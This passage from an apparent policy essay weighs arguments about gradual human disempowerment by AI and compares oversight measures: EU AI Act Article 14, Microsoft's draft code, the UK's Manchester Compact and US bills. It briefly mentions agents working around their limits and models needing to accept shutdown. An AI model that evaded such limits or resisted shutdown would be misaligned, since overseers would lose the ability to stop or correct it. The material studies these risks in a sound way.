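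*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how the loss could become permanent. An institution that treats human judgement as an expensive bottleneck will bypass it. People then get less practice and their judgement gets worse, which makes bypassing them look even more reasonable. Eventually they may keep the right to vote but lack the expertise to challenge the machines' decisions. This resembles Bainbridge's account of operators who lose their skills, but it would affect a whole government, and nobody has yet measured it at that scale.

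### Votes, wealth and resistance

Some legal scholars are less worried. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. This is an important difference from a sudden takeover, but it does not fully answer the argument, because Kulveit and colleagues already assume that elections continue. They doubt that elections will have as much effect when politicians rely on AI to draft, interpret and carry out the law.

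The comparison with oil states can also be disputed. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) cites Norway, a democracy that puts its oil profits into a fund that plausibly benefits most citizens. Norway shows that a government with resource wealth can keep serving its people. However, it was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so it cannot show what happens when a state hardly needs anyone's labour.

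*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes taxing AI use now, before governments lose their incentive to do so. It overstates the danger by saying that most citizens of countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Many of them live comfortably but have little say in how their country is run, which is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, where people are well off but have lost influence.

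Tom Davidson gives the most detailed reply in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* (2025), a set of notes that Davidson calls very rough. Davidson argues that if AI systems do what their owners want, the owners will receive the income from the systems' work and can tax any income the systems earn for themselves. Power would then become concentrated in a small group of officials, executives and investors, but humans as a whole would not lose it. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power to well-behaved AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

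This is a good objection to the claim that all of humanity would be disempowered, but it is little comfort to anyone outside the small group. Someone who has lost their job and political influence may not care much whether a machine or a few dozen people now make the decisions. Shares are also a less secure source of power than work, because they are worth something only as long as the state protects their owners.

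Davidson also argues that handing decisions to AI isn't necessarily bad. People are often selfish and incompetent, so it might be a grave mistake not to hand control to a wiser AI that shared their interests. Davidson adds that a gradual problem gives people time to respond, but this helps only if they keep the means to respond, which Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests how to tell dependence from disempowerment. People constantly delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the goals, the rules and who has authority. They are permanently disempowered only if they lose that influence and have no realistic way to get it back. A town that lets agents run its benefits office still has control if the council can change the rules and the town employs people who could run the office themselves. If the town has dismissed everyone who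 knew how to run it, the council may have very little control in practice, even if it keeps its legal power.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers. The Luddites broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and screenwriters have recently gone on strike over the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, so they may be better at organising. The European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions, so the process is unlikely to be uniform worldwide. Jedlička is probably right that it would not be smooth, but concedes that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived. Resistance could protect people's influence, or it could fail and give rulers a reason to automate the police.

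Another objection, in *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, is that the argument assumes institutions now serve people well enough for people's corrections to work. If they don't, anyone who wants to preserve people's influence will also have to repair institutions that already ignore them.

### What laws and official proposals protect

None of the main official measures bans fully autonomous agents in general. They protect different human jobs, and most of them are not yet in force:

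| Measure | Human jobs it protects | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 of the EU's AI Act | Checking results and stopping the system; also approval for one use, biometric identification | Law, but applies only from December 2027 |
| Microsoft's draft code of conduct | Setting limits and stopping the system | Draft |
| Manchester Compact, proposed by the UK | Intervening in the system's work and reporting harm | Proposal |
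| Bills before the US Congress | Mainly approving or blocking models, not their individual actions; one would also make developers answer for harm | Not law |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires designers to make high-risk AI systems that people can oversee effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much, interpret the system's output, override it and stop it safely. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and where people use it.

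The article does not generally require a person to approve each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities, who are among the most likely users.

Most of the agents that companies now run without people would fall outside Article 14, because it covers only uses that the Act classes as high-risk. Recruitment is one such use, so Mona's hiring of baristas in Stockholm might need effective oversight, but its orders for rubber gloves would not. The rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in June the EU delayed them. *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement carried by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and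 August 2, 2028 for those built into products. *Article 14* on artificialintelligenceact.eu confirms that the delay covers human oversight.

Microsoft has set out a similar principle for its own models. In November 2025 its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, promised to put human control ahead of maximum capability, as Albergotti (2025) reported in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* rejected the idea of an unlimited system "with high degrees of autonomy". In September 2026 the company published a draft code of conduct that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules, which directly addresses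 agents that find ways past their limits. However, Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and the company can rewrite it.

On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants the group to adopt the Manchester Compact. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that the compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. "Control" could mean anything from approving every command to holding an off-switch, so governments could sign such an agreement and still disagree about what it requires.

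The American proposals mostly concern what happens before an agent starts work. *Transformer*'s *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three, each of which would create a regulator that could block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Liability would let victims sue, but a company could still run its agents without human supervision.

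Article 14 and Microsoft's draft both protect the human job of stopping the system, which is also the job that Mitchell and colleagues have the best case for keeping. It is uncertain whether people could stop much more capable agents. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).
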